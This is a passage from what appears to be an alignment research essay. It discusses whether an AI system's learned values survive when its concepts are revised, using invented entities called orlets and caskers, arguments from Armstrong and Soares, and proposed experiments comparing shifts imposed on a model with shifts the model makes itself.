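| Longer reasoning | The model loses track of the options | Unshifted copies also become inconsistent as they reason for longer |
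| Any retraining design | The new ontology fades before the test | A copy passes the manipulation check after training but fails it after the choices |

The last problem can develop quickly. When Sobotka and colleagues stopped adding sentences about the invented entities and continued ordinary training, the models lost the grouping within a few hundred steps. In an experiment on values, a copy that forgets about caskers and goes back to protecting orlets would look like evidence of robustness.

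The attitudes expressed in the documents also need a control, as they did with the careless engineers. In the study of first-person reactions, matched adapters trained on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations didn't reproduce the change in belief. For the orlets, the control documents should show as much sympathy for animals as the other documents do.

### From imposed shifts to revisions a system makes itself

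The dispute is about capable systems that revise their own concepts, whereas these designs impose a shift on a small model. Armstrong connects the two in the AXRP interview. Soares has argued that at some point an AI will be able to extend its capabilities to new situations much more easily than its values. Armstrong says a gain in capability can be thought of as a change in the system's model of the world. He expects the result to go badly wrong if the system's goals keep their original definitions while the model changes, but if the goals change along with the model, part of the alignment problem is solved.

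People who think learned values are fragile can argue that a small model's success is weak evidence about more capable systems. The experimenter chose the new concepts and described them in human language, perhaps including an obvious counterpart to the old concept. A more capable system could invent concepts that nobody has a word for. It would also optimise harder, reflect on its conflicts and revise its world model many times. If a value has a 95% chance of surviving each revision, it has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them.

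The robust-values camp can answer that an imposed shift is a harsher test than one the model makes itself, because it is sudden and unrelated to anything the model was trying to do. A system that revises its own concepts does so while using them, which gives its values a chance to adjust, and a system that understands its situation has a reason to carry its goals over to the new concepts. On this view, a value that survives an imposed shift in a small model should do even better in a capable one, and if a value breaks, the small model may only have been too limited to translate it.

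Supporters of either answer can discount results they dislike, but parts of both answers are testable. The 36% figure assumes that each shift independently has a 5% chance of removing the value. If instead 95% of copies have a value that always survives and 5% have one that is lost at the first shift, retention after that shift would still be 95%, but every surviving copy would also keep its value through the next 19. Shifting the surviving copies a second and third time would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

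In a few historical cases, people made the revisions themselves. Armstrong cites the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, and regards it as a successful extension of a moral value far beyond what its authors intended. The example is less neutral than it seems, because the people who call it a success hold the values it produced. Someone from 1776 might have called it a replacement of the original value. Armstrong also says that such extensions can fail, and that how well they work is more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

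An experimenter could compare imposed and self-made shifts using pairs of copies of the same agent. One copy manages a simulated pond where glowing animals sometimes lose their shells and shells sometimes go dark, until it works out for itself that an orlet is two organisms. The other reads documents describing exactly what the first copy concluded. Both then face the same choices. OPINE-World would suit this design because the experimenter could copy its written ontology exactly, though its goal is also written down rather than held as a value in a network's weights.

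If both members of each pair retain the value equally often, imposed shifts are a reasonable substitute for self-made ones in models of that size. The experimenter would then need to repeat the comparison with larger models rather than guess the trend, because capable systems have both more training and more weights, and these had opposite effects in Sobotka and colleagues' experiments. More training before the models saw the new facts strengthened their use of categories, while more weights with the same data weakened it.
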